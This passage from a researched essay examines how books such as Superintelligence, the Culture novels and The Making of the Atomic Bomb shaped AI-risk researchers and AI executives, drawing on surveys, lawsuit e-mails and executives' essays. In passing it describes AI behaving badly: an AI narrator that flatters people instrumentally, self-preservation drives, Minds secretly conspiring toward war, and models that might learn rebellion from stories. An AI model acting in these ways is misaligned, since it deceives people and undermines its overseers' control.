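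Harms's *Crystal Society*, the first novel of his *Crystal* trilogy, dramatizes the second step. The narrator is one of several goals sharing a robot's mind, and it wants human esteem. It is often pleasant to people, but only because that serves its purpose. The reader who credited the trilogy with leading them to Bostrom said it had helped them grasp the difference between quantitative and qualitative intelligence, or between a mind that does more of the same thinking and one that thinks better. Harms says several people in AI safety have told him the novel changed their lives. They may well be right, but he does not identify them, so nobody else can check what they believed before reading it.

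### What 217 people told Open Philanthropy

From September to November 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on AI risk, asked people how they had come to the kind of work it supports. Eli Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy wanted to make better decisions about which recruitment efforts to fund.

Most respondents did or were considering longtermist work, which aims to protect the long-run future. That includes work on AI risk, preventing engineered pandemics and building up effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked advisers to nominate people whose careers they thought especially valuable, and some of those advisers worked at organisations the survey covered. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offered them $200 each, and got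 217 replies to a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

Respondents first answered an open question about what had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background such as siblings or classmates. Each picked about four top factors, which gave 867 entries. Later they rated 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups from a list. An item gained 10 points for "helped me a lot", 3 for "helped" and 1 for "slightly helped", and lost the same numbers for harm. Respondents also chose the three items that had helped them most.

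Open Philanthropy combined the answers in several ways, and the approximate shares came out as follows.

| Kind of influence | Share among the 34 listed items | Share with personal contacts included |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | 40% |
| Books, posts and other content | 20–30% | 15% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | 10% |
| Particular people | not included | 30% |

The works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer, best known for his arguments about poverty and animals, scored near the top on several measures, and each author did about as well as whole organisations. The best items got about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than 10 per cent of the total. Open Philanthropy had thought a wider spread plausible, with a few efforts mattering over a hundred times more than the rest.

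The 15 per cent figure covers only the 38 per cent of entries in the open question that named a particular person or one of the 34 items. The other 62 per cent ranged from a supportive family to medical school. Written works on the list therefore made up only about 6 per cent of everything people considered a top factor. That understates the share for reading as a whole, because a novel that was not on the list would have been counted in the other 62 per cent. The share is still modest for a group whose members are often described as having been converted by books.

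The scores also don't measure whether a book convinced people that AI was dangerous, because Open Philanthropy asked what had helped them to do good. Someone who rated Bostrom highly may have changed their mind because of him, or may have already agreed with him and found a research topic in his book.

Respondents first met effective altruism or related ideas at a median age of 20, and the median year was 2015. Open Philanthropy found that a friend, relative or other personal contact played some part in that first contact for 79 of the 217 respondents. School and university classes introduced about 4 per cent, more than Bostrom's work did. Most who credited Bostrom had therefore probably met related ideas before they read him. *Methods of Rationality* was a more common starting point for these respondents than for those in a broader survey of effective altruists that year. Some readers got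 Bostrom's argument second-hand, from a long post about superintelligence on the popular blog *Wait But Why*.

Rose had to decide how to divide credit between a book and the person who recommended it. If a friend casually mentioned *Methods of Rationality* and the respondent loved it and then spent a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose counted the novel as the introduction, though he could reasonably have counted the friend instead.

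The wording of a question also changed the answers. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents. About a fifth of them had named one listed item as a top factor in their lives, but preferred another item they had not mentioned once they saw the full list. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of their field, would read what they wrote under their own names. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when people answered from the list and thirteenth or fifteenth when they answered unprompted.

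Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which was open to anyone in the movement and had roughly ten times as many respondents, also suggests that other people are important. The influences its respondents chose most often were personal contacts, the 80,000 Hours website, the charity evaluator GiveWell and local groups.

### Readers who might have come anyway

Baruch Fischhoff's point about historical analogies also applies to books, because people who read *Superintelligence* and then did nothing about AI risk are easy to overlook. Open Philanthropy surveyed almost nobody who had looked into such work and turned away, and Rose acknowledges that the results are mainly about success stories.

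Some readers have said that these books did not persuade them. One mathematics graduate read *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and took an introductory course on AI safety, but reported still not understanding why people thought the subject important. Nobody knows how common this is. Far more people have read *Superintelligence* than work on AI risk, so most of its readers did not go on to work in the field, though many may have become more worried.

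The people who did take up the work were already unusual before they read the books. Open Philanthropy found that 68 per cent of its respondents had studied science, engineering or mathematics, and 61 per cent had studied at one of fifteen top-ranked universities. Harms's doubt about himself and *Dune* applies to them too, because a liking for abstract argument could explain both their reading and their choice of work.

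When Open Philanthropy asked respondents at what age they would ideally have encountered these ideas, several who named an age below 16 explained that they had already been very interested in ethics and in intellectual approaches to doing good. Rose warns that people may overestimate how much their younger selves agreed with them. Thirteen respondents had also encountered two separate parts of the movement, such as Bostrom's work and effective altruism, before learning that the two were connected. If they had missed one book, they would quite likely have arrived by the other route. Rose suspects that more respondents had this experience, because the questionnaire did not ask about it.

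On the other hand, Turner dismissed the danger before he took it seriously, so a prior belief in it probably did not draw him to the novel. Enjoying abstract argument also does not necessarily lead someone to worry about AI risk. The same bright teenager might have become a theoretical physicist, or an AI engineer who never thought about catastrophe.

The books probably most affected when people came to AI risk and which version of the argument they learned. Many would have heard about AI risk eventually, especially after ChatGPT came out in 2022. But Rose thinks most of the influences in the survey took effect between 2015 and 2018, when there was much less about it elsewhere, and anyone who started then learned to think about a single machine with a fixed goal, because that is what Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly wrote about. Turner's gift to his brother is a single case with no comparison,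 but one could test part of this by giving the novel to a randomly chosen half of a group of interested students and asking all of them about their work ten years later.

### Who the shared reading puts off

A shared set of books can also keep people out. Ten of the 34 items in Open Philanthropy's survey had some connection to the rationality community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong. On average, these ten drew more negative reactions than the rest, even when respondents thought they had done a lot of good overall. The respondents were people who had stayed, and anyone the essays or the novel had repelled completely would not have been invited.

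Interviews with British AI researchers raise a similar worry about a different set of books. For *What AI researchers read*, the literary scholars Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard asked twenty of them what they read for pleasure. In *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (2022), Dillon reports that one of the country's major AI research centres had named two communal areas after the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Iain M. Banks. One researcher took the names as a sign that she ought to read both writers. Dillon thinks shared reading helps hold a group together but may exclude people who do not know the works, particularly if most are by white British and American men, as the interviews suggested.

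Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard found that literature played a part in six areas: research focus, career choice, the formation of communities, science communication, ethical thinking, and imagining the societies a technology might produce. Some of the effects were small. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made a team working on network technology think about a cooler interface, though it wasn't the source of their research ideas. The effect was deeper for one researcher, who wanted to become an expert in cognitive robotics largely because of Asimov's robot stories, whose heroine, Susan Calvin, is a robot psychologist. Another, who works on computers that respond to emotion, said that Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of how people behave.

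The researchers mentioned the films of Andrei Tarkovsky and Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* when discussing ethical questions. They drew on two series to think about future societies: Banks's *Culture* novels, in which people live comfortably alongside very powerful AIs, and Kim Stanley Robinson's *Mars* trilogy. They also cited the Bloomsbury group of writers and artists as one model for life after work. They mentioned *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* too, but often because the public knew them and researchers had to explain why their own work was different.

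Little of this resembles Turner's or Joseph's account. Dillon's examples show fiction affecting what researchers build, how they explain it and what they hope for, but hardly show it affecting how likely they think a catastrophe is. If anything, the *Culture* novels might make superintelligence look attractive. So people who work on AI risk may have grown up on different stories from other people who work on AI. Twenty interviews in one country are too few to establish that, and *What AI researchers read* is a self-described pilot.

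Dillon is also sceptical of the best-known stories of direct influence. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in his fiction, as people often say. His novel about a lift into space did inspire Marvin Minsky to spend six months trying to design one with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, but they failed. A more recent Hungarian review of the research, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effects on the public are complex and depend heavily on context.

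### What AI experts know and how worried they are

If the books persuade people, AI experts who know the ideas in them should be more worried than those who do not. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics. (P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field asked how well they knew several AI safety terms, including instrumental convergence, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

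Only 21 per cent of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard the name. The paper's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all, which understates their familiarity. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Among people who knew a lot about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

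Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That is possible, but worry can also lead people to read. About 9 per cent of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a single AI safety fellowship that selects people who are both concerned and well read. Even a group that small could produce much of a weak correlation without reading having changed anyone's mind.

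Experts can also reach Bostrom's conclusions without knowing his terms. Of Field's respondents, 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge on their own in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 37 per cent knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the standard name for the argument behind that claim. While 77 per cent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so many respondents evidently held both views.

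Field also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence about cause than any of the correlations. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. The first two were Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* and an essay on alignment by Russell whose title recalls Rutherford's remark about moonshine. The third was a dramatic account of the near future from *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but Field could not distinguish the change from chance.

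Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is also very different from reading a novel four times as a teenager. But the experiment does make it unlikely that experts are sceptical simply because nobody has shown them the argument, or that one good essay would persuade most of them.

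Several participants objected to the form of what they had read. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" and said there was no evidence. Another compared the reasoning to Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations from the growth of computing power. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert said it was that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. These readers already had technical objections, and the vivid storytelling seems to have given them another reason to distrust what they read.

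Vael Gates interviewed around a hundred AI researchers in 2022 and found that they preferred material by other machine learning researchers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. *Superintelligence* has little of the technical detail they wanted, since Bostrom wrote it before the systems they work on existed. Field's most worried respondents knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning. Recruiting through philosophy and fan fiction will tend to attract people who are comfortable reasoning about machines nobody has built, and persuading engineers may require a different approach.

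## What the heads of AI companies read and cite, 2010 to 2026

Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014, and Sam Altman did so in February 2015. Both repeated Bostrom's warning, and in December 2015 they helped found OpenAI to build the technology he was warning about. The heads of other leading AI companies have also named books and films that mattered to them, though often in interviews given years after the decisions those works might explain.

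### Legg, Hassabis and the founding of DeepMind

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had formed his expectations about AI around 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The book convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would grow exponentially for decades. If so, learning methods that improve with more of both would become steadily more valuable.

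Kurzweil expected computers to match human intelligence by 2029. At the end of 2011 Legg wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average, so he held this view long before chatbots made it common. The only evidence that he got it from Kurzweil is his later recollection, but the two forecasts are close enough that the connection is believable. He could also have got the idea elsewhere, since Vernor Vinge had already based a similar forecast on the growth of computer hardware.

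Legg did not share Kurzweil's optimism. He ended his 2008 doctoral thesis by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and in 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Kurzweil's book seems to have given him a timetable but not his view of the danger. DeepMind then worked on general learning methods while most AI companies sold narrower products, which fits that timetable.

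Hassabis more often mentions the *Culture* novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. The Culture is a civilisation of humans and machines in which vastly intelligent AIs called Minds run the spaceships and artificial worlds, and nobody has to work. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects his remarks from 2018 to 2023. He has called the novels "formative" and the best picture of a future after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

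He made all of these remarks at least eight years after he co-founded DeepMind. They are good evidence of the future he hopes for, but they don't explain any particular decision. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly insisted on an ethics board and a ban on military uses. Nothing in the novels suggests those terms, since the Culture fights wars and its Minds build the weapons.

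### Musk's novels and Bostrom's warning

Musk has named more books than any other AI executive. He and his company xAI have cited two of them in ways that don't bear directly on how dangerous AI is. He says that Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* helped him through a teenage crisis about the meaning of life by teaching him that the hard part is working out which question to ask. When xAI released its chatbot Grok in 2023, it announced that it had modelled Grok on the guide in the novel. Musk also says that Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series, in which a mathematician tries to shorten a coming dark age, taught him to prolong civilisation, and he connects that lesson to founding the rocket company SpaceX.

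In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research. Musk was already worried about AI before the book came out. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on the field, and he brought up *The Terminator*. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had warned him about AI when they met in 2012. That conversation probably influenced Musk before the book did, though the book may have strengthened his worry and suggested what research to fund.

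In 2015 SpaceX named two of its floating landing platforms *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, after ships in Banks's novel *The Player of Games*. (Boucher and McAvan describe the platforms as rockets named after ships in another Banks novel, *Excession*.) Musk registered the office that manages his family's money as Excession, and in 2018 he called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks describes.

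At a conference in June 2016, Musk said that if AI far surpassed people, we would be like house cats to it, and that he did not like that idea. He suggested a "neural lace", a term from Banks's novels for a device that grows into the brain and links it to computers. He co-founded Neuralink, which develops brain implants, the same year. This is the clearest case of a novel contributing to one of his decisions about AI. The term and probably some of the ambition came from Banks, but the technology did not, since researchers had been putting electrodes into brains for decades.

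But Banks gives little reason to think the plan would work. People in his novels can have a neural lace and still leave the important decisions to the Minds, which remain far cleverer. When Musk was reading *Excession*, Vice's *why are elon musk and mark zuckerberg reading utopian sci fi* pointed out that the Culture looks a lot like the AI-run society he had warned about.

### Altman and the e-mails from the lawsuit

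In February 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject and restated Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine a use for more resources. The post is unusually clear evidence of what an executive took from a book, because he wrote it down at the time and repeated part of the book's argument.

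But Altman was also talking to people who knew these arguments, and he might well have reached the same view without the book. In the second part of the post, he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who would later lead Anthropic.

In his May 2015 e-mail to Musk proposing a "Manhattan Project for AI", Altman reasoned that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. He added this step himself, since Bostrom's argument does not cover who should build AI. Someone who accepted everything in *Superintelligence* could have reached the opposite conclusion, because another competitor gives every company less time to be careful.

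The e-mail became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. His filings, and a selection that OpenAI published in its defence, contain messages from 2015 onwards, mostly about hiring, money and who would control the organisation. In one exchange, however, the founders discuss something they have read and draw a policy conclusion from it.

In his December 2015 essay *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander worried that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help whoever was least careful. Someone sent Musk a link, and he forwarded it. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the argument in a reply to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder. Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, it would make sense "to start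 being less open", and Musk replied "Yup."

This passes the first test of influence, since the essay came before the conclusion, and it comes closer to passing the third than anything the executives have said in interviews. OpenAI did become less open. In 2019 it at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, and in 2023 it published almost no technical detail about GPT-4. It is harder to tell whether this passes the second test, because Sutskever wrote in the same message that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being since it helped with recruitment, which suggests he already saw openness as a means to an end. By 2023 OpenAI also had customers and competitors, which gave it a commercial reason for secrecy. The e-mails are also a selective record, because both sides in the lawsuit chose which ones to show.

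Altman's best-known reference to fiction is the word "her", which he posted on X on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with an AI, voiced by Scarlett Johansson, and learns that it is in love with 641 other people. It eventually leaves him, along with all the other AIs of its kind. Altman had said in September 2023 that the film was remarkably prophetic about how people would use AI.

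That same month, according to Johansson, Altman asked her to voice ChatGPT, and she declined. After the demonstration she complained that one of the voices, Sky, sounded eerily like hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said it belonged to another actress, whom the company had hired before Altman approached Johansson.

The request suggests that *Her* influenced how Altman wanted the product to sound, but not that it changed his view of the risks. The film shows one such risk, that a company selling an affectionate machine can hurt customers who grow attached to it. Altman's remark about how people would use AI did not mention that part of the story.

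### What Amodei took from Banks, Sagan and Joy

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how AI could cure diseases, reduce poverty and strengthen democracy. He took the title from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan. Amodei wrote that people often discuss radical AI futures in an excessively "sci-fi" tone, which makes their claims seem unreal and brings in unstated assumptions about which futures are desirable.

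Amodei ended the essay by discussing a science fiction novel, Banks's *The Player of Games*. In it, a man from a cooperative society called the Culture travels to a brutal empire that chooses its ruler through a complicated board game. Each player's strategy reflects their politics, and the visitor beats the emperor by playing in the spirit of the Culture. Amodei concluded that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy". A MetaFilter post, *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), quotes his explanation that these values are the sum of many small decisions that tend to pull everyone onto the same side.

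Like Yudkowsky's Harry, the visitor wins because his author decided he would. In the novel, the empire also falls because the Culture's secret service, Special Circumstances, has planned the whole visit to bring it down, an armed drone protects the visitor, and the Culture's technology is far superior. A reader could equally conclude that the side with the best machines wins and can then safely be kind.

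Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, partly by denying those states advanced computer chips. He would have little need for this policy if he trusted good values to win without help, so his policies do not depend on the hopeful reading of the novel. The novel seems to have helped him describe an outcome he wanted for other reasons.

Amodei's second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is about the dangers of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he wrote it to jar others and provoke a public debate. The essay opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself.

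Amodei's comparison of humanity's passage to adolescence makes the passage seem unavoidable before he has argued that it is, because a teenager cannot decline to grow up. He calls the passage "inevitable" and argues separately that if one company or country stopped, others would continue. Someone who thought governments could agree to stop would reject that argument and would have no reason to accept the comparison either.

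Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* has a better claim to have influenced him. Amodei says that he read it when it came out and that it "had a profound impact" on him. He quotes Joy's warning about misuse by small groups and builds on it in four steps:

1. An attack that kills very many people requires both the wish to do it and the ability.
2. People able to make a biological weapon usually have long training, a stable career and a lot to lose, so few of them want to.
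3. An AI that patiently guides someone through the process would give the ability to people who have the wish but not the training.
4. There are many more such people, and only one has to succeed.

Amodei adds to Joy's warning an explanation of why expertise has protected us and why AI in particular might remove that protection. He considers the best objection to be that people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for a project lasting months, but he thinks this is too flimsy to rely on. He also rejects Joy's remedy, relinquishment.

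Amodei wrote about Joy's influence some 25 years after reading him, so the evidence for it is his own recollection. He also has a professional background in biology and could have seen the danger without Joy. Anthropic's safeguards followed its own tests, which by mid-2025 suggested that its models might double or triple someone's chance of success in several relevant areas. Reading Joy may have led Amodei to look for this danger early, but the test results are reason enough to act on it.

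Fiction also appears in Amodei's essay as a possible cause of disaster. AI models learn from text that includes many stories in which machines rebel, and he suggests that a model might come to expect itself to rebel. Anthropic therefore trains its model Claude on a detailed description of a good AI, which it calls a constitution. Amodei compares this to a child imitating the heroes of books. He treats stories as data that might change a model's behaviour whether or not they are realistic, and researchers can test this by training models on different texts.

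### Why readers of the Culture novels disagree

Educating Silicon's *my ai reading list* (2025) reports that the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels, is by far the most common answer when people describe a good future with AI, even though humanity is "in some senses disempowered" in it. Admirers and critics of the novels mostly agree about what happens in them but disagree about what anyone can infer from it.

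*The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, a critical account of the Culture series in The New Atlantis, describes a society in which AIs called Minds hold all the power and are entirely benevolent, and people can do nearly anything they like because the Minds allow it. In a 1994 essay on the Culture, Banks explained that its AIs are designed, mostly by other AIs, to want to live, to want to understand things and to enjoy existence. He did not explain how the first designers achieved this, and a novelist has no need to, but alignment researchers are trying to solve that problem. The novels therefore begin after the difficulty that worries Bostrom and Yudkowsky is over.

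Banks's novels can therefore help readers consider whether a life without work or danger, under the care of machines, would be worth living. He explored that question in nine novels and several stories, and a reader who imagines living in that world learns something about their own preferences. Whether anyone could build such machines, or keep them benevolent, is a factual question, and the novels are not evidence about it.

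Hassabis and Amodei mostly use the Culture as an example of a future to aim for, which is reasonable as long as they don't treat it as evidence that we will get there. Musk's worry that people will become AI's house cats also fits the novels, because the people in them depend on the goodwill of beings they could not overrule. In *Excession*, a group of Minds, the AIs that run the Culture, secretly conspires to start a war, and it takes other Minds to expose them. This could be an argument for having many AIs watch each other, but the humans have hardly any say in the matter, which could be a reason not to build Minds at all.

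Executives can be similarly selective about the novels' politics. Banks was a socialist, and Blood Knife observed that the Culture would actively seek to take power away from men like Musk and Jeff Bezos, not merely ignore them. An executive can admire the machines and leave out the abolition of money. But in the novels, the abundance the Minds produce benefits everyone because nobody owns it, so an executive who leaves that out needs another explanation of how the benefits of AI will reach everyone.

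### Misreading and promotion

The novelist Charles Stross thinks that technology billionaires have misunderstood science fiction. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, Stross says they read cyberpunk novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". He adds that science fiction writers are entertainers who invent a terrible machine because it makes a good setting for a detective story. His criticism fits Altman's use of *Her* fairly well, but it does not fit the Culture, which Banks intended as a place he would like to live, or Amodei's use of Joy, whose warning he took as Joy intended it.

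In a 2021 essay, the historian Jill Lepore argued that *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, one of Musk's favourite books, mocks the very rich, who order custom-made luxury planets in the story, and that Musk had missed the joke. Adams also makes fun of people who look for an answer before they understand the question, and readers are free to take that lesson from the book even if he did not emphasise it. But Lepore's concern extends beyond the novel. She told Scientific American that an "Artificial State" is replacing democratic government, so that machines owned by corporations govern people who never consented to it. On that view, whether Musk understands Adams matters less than the fact that nobody elected him to act on his interpretation.

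Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, criticised technology executives' fears about AI rather than their hopes for it. In a 2017 essay for *BuzzFeed News*, he discussed Musk's example of an AI that sets out to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more of them. Chiang argued that technology companies already pursue one goal in this way, whatever the harm, and that their heads imagine a superintelligence that acts like a start-up because they cannot imagine anything else.

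He may be right about where the fear comes from, but that does not make it false, since a machine could have the same fault as a company. His essay is more useful as a prediction that executives will overlook the danger from their own firms. Amodei is a partial exception. He lists AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power, and admits that this is awkward for someone who runs one, but he ranks them below China, competing democracies and other non-democratic countries with large data centres.

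The physicist and writer Adam Becker traces the whole outlook to a few enthusiasts. According to Lawfare's review of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), Yudkowsky, Vinge and Kurzweil created a loosely shared vision long before ChatGPT, and Becker takes it seriously but argues that it is terribly wrong. Legg's history supports this account of the outlook's origins, but he took from Kurzweil a claim about computing power that anyone could check against later figures, rather than a myth.

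In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) accuses the AI industry of using the cultural legacy of science fiction to overstate what its products can do. He argues that fiction also narrows thought by making some ideas attractive whether or not they are sound, and that stories written as entertainment cannot serve as valid forecasts. These warnings are fair, but he is less fair to Bostrom. Grba objects that software built to pursue a set goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom argues that a machine may seek power as a means to some other goal. Grba also says that Bostrom does not explain how superintelligence would emerge, although a chapter of *Superintelligence* compares several routes to it.

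Boucher and McAvan make the charge of promotion more carefully. They think Banks supplies a ready-made picture that makes present upheaval look necessary for a good future, much as Special Circumstances, in his Culture novels, does cruel things for kind reasons. In their view, executives are not simply trying to turn novels into fact. Their evidence is uneven. They count Altman among those who have declared a preference for Banks, but in his case they cite only commentators who associate OpenAI with the Culture.

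The e-mails from the lawsuit can be used to partly check public statements against private ones, as Khong did with officials' statements about Vietnam. The founders of OpenAI worried privately about a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and in February 2016 Musk told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress. So they did not invent their alarm for an audience, though it also helped them argue for an organisation of their own. The Culture appears mainly in interviews, essays and the names of boats, as one would expect if its main use were to inspire other people.

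### When reading came with a cost

An executive who cites a book only for promotion has little reason to give anything up for it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, came across Yudkowsky's writing in 2009 and arranged to meet him. He has since given millions of dollars to research on AI risk and helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He had already made his money and had no AI product to advertise, so commercial advantage doesn't explain the gifts well. But he also invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, and has profited from the technology that worries him.

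Musk's $10 million donation in January 2015 was also a cost, though a small one for him, and he was worried before he read Bostrom. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has had a continuing cost since mid-2025, when it began running classifiers, extra programs that detect and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei says that for some models the classifiers account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of inference (running a trained model to answer users). They reduce Anthropic's profit on every answer, and competitors without them can charge less.

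Amodei's use of Joy's work is the best example among the heads of AI companies, because he names the work, explains the reasoning he took from it and describes a measure against the same danger. Anthropic might still have used classifiers without Joy's influence, because they also protect the company from the scandal and lawsuits that would follow an attack, and a reputation for caution may attract customers.

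No book explains why Anthropic accepted a larger risk in early 2026. Goldman (2026) reports in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was declaring the company a "supply chain risk" after it failed to agree terms with the Pentagon. The dispute concerned limits on military use, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei had warned about both a few weeks earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*, so he was at least acting consistently with what he had written.

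Competition limited how much Anthropic would give up. Goldman also reports that the company had recently revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more powerful models. It would no longer unilaterally hold back a new model just because it did not yet know how to make it safe. Google had gone further in February 2025, when it dropped a promise not to use AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

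## The making of the atomic bomb as a lesson for AI developers, 2015 to 2026

In the May 2015 e-mail that led to OpenAI, Sam Altman asked Elon Musk whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The Tech Emails Files, an archive of corporate messages from public records, lists the e-mail as a document from Musk's lawsuit. The text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* describes the project Altman meant, in which a non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and staff would receive start-up-style pay. He thought he could recruit many of the 50 or so best people in the field.

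The US Army ran the original Manhattan Project, and its famous physicists were a small part of it. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4 per cent of the budget. The factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium, received 80 per cent. In June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, almost one in a thousand Americans.

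Altman's comparison to the Manhattan Project included its brilliant scientists but not its factories, and OpenAI soon lacked the industrial-scale funding it needed. In February 2016 Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years. By December 2018 Musk was telling OpenAI's leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed billions every year.

### Rhodes and his readers in AI

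Many AI developers know this history from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), a long account that runs from the physics of the early twentieth century to Hiroshima and its aftermath. In the 2023 interview *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, the podcaster Patel told Rhodes that people working on AI had recommended the book to him and that it had become a cult classic among them. The title of a later article in The Information, Weinberg's *Visiting Anthropic’s Favorite Atomic Author*, suggests that the book is especially popular at Anthropic. These sources are evidence that people in the field read the book, but they don't show that it changed anyone's decisions.

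Rhodes had not known about these readers until Patel described them. He replied that he and Patel must talk later about unintended consequences, a subject that fascinated him and a title he was considering for his next book. He neither endorsed nor rejected the readers' comparison.

Patel explained why the book reminds AI researchers of their own work. He compared Szilard's chain reaction, an early scientific hint of what was coming, to the discovery that a neural network can learn almost any function. He also mentioned scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's size and how well it predicts text. Researchers extend the curve and expect something like human intelligence a few steps later. Patel said that in their minds they must be at about page 400 of the book.

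Scaling laws are less like the early calculations of a bomb's critical mass than they seem. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in England, estimated that a bomb would need about a pound of uranium-235. This was far too low, but the quantity they were estimating was definite, and better measurements could correct their figure. A scaling law estimates how well a model will predict text. It does not give the size at which a model becomes dangerous, and there may be no such size. A researcher who feels that he is on page 400 of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* is also assuming that his own work will lead to something like a bomb.

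Readers often conclude from the book that nobody could have prevented the bomb. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, concludes more broadly that any weapon that can be built apparently will be. That is too strong, since the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but a history of a successful weapon gives readers little reason to think of such cases. Rhodes was more careful, telling Patel that the bomb was essentially inevitable once physicists understood fission, though it might not have come so quickly without the war.

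The qualification matters because the date of the bomb depended on a few people. According to Ord, the American programme spent its first three years under a slow, badly run committee. When the British sent a report in 1941 showing that a bomb was feasible, the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from England to find out why nobody had replied, and his visit helped to start the real effort. Ord doubts that, without British help, the Americans would have had a bomb before the war ended. Even if Altman was right that humanity will almost certainly develop AI, the developers may still affect when it arrives, and a few years could affect how well prepared people are.

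### Hinton's quotation and the film *Oppenheimer*

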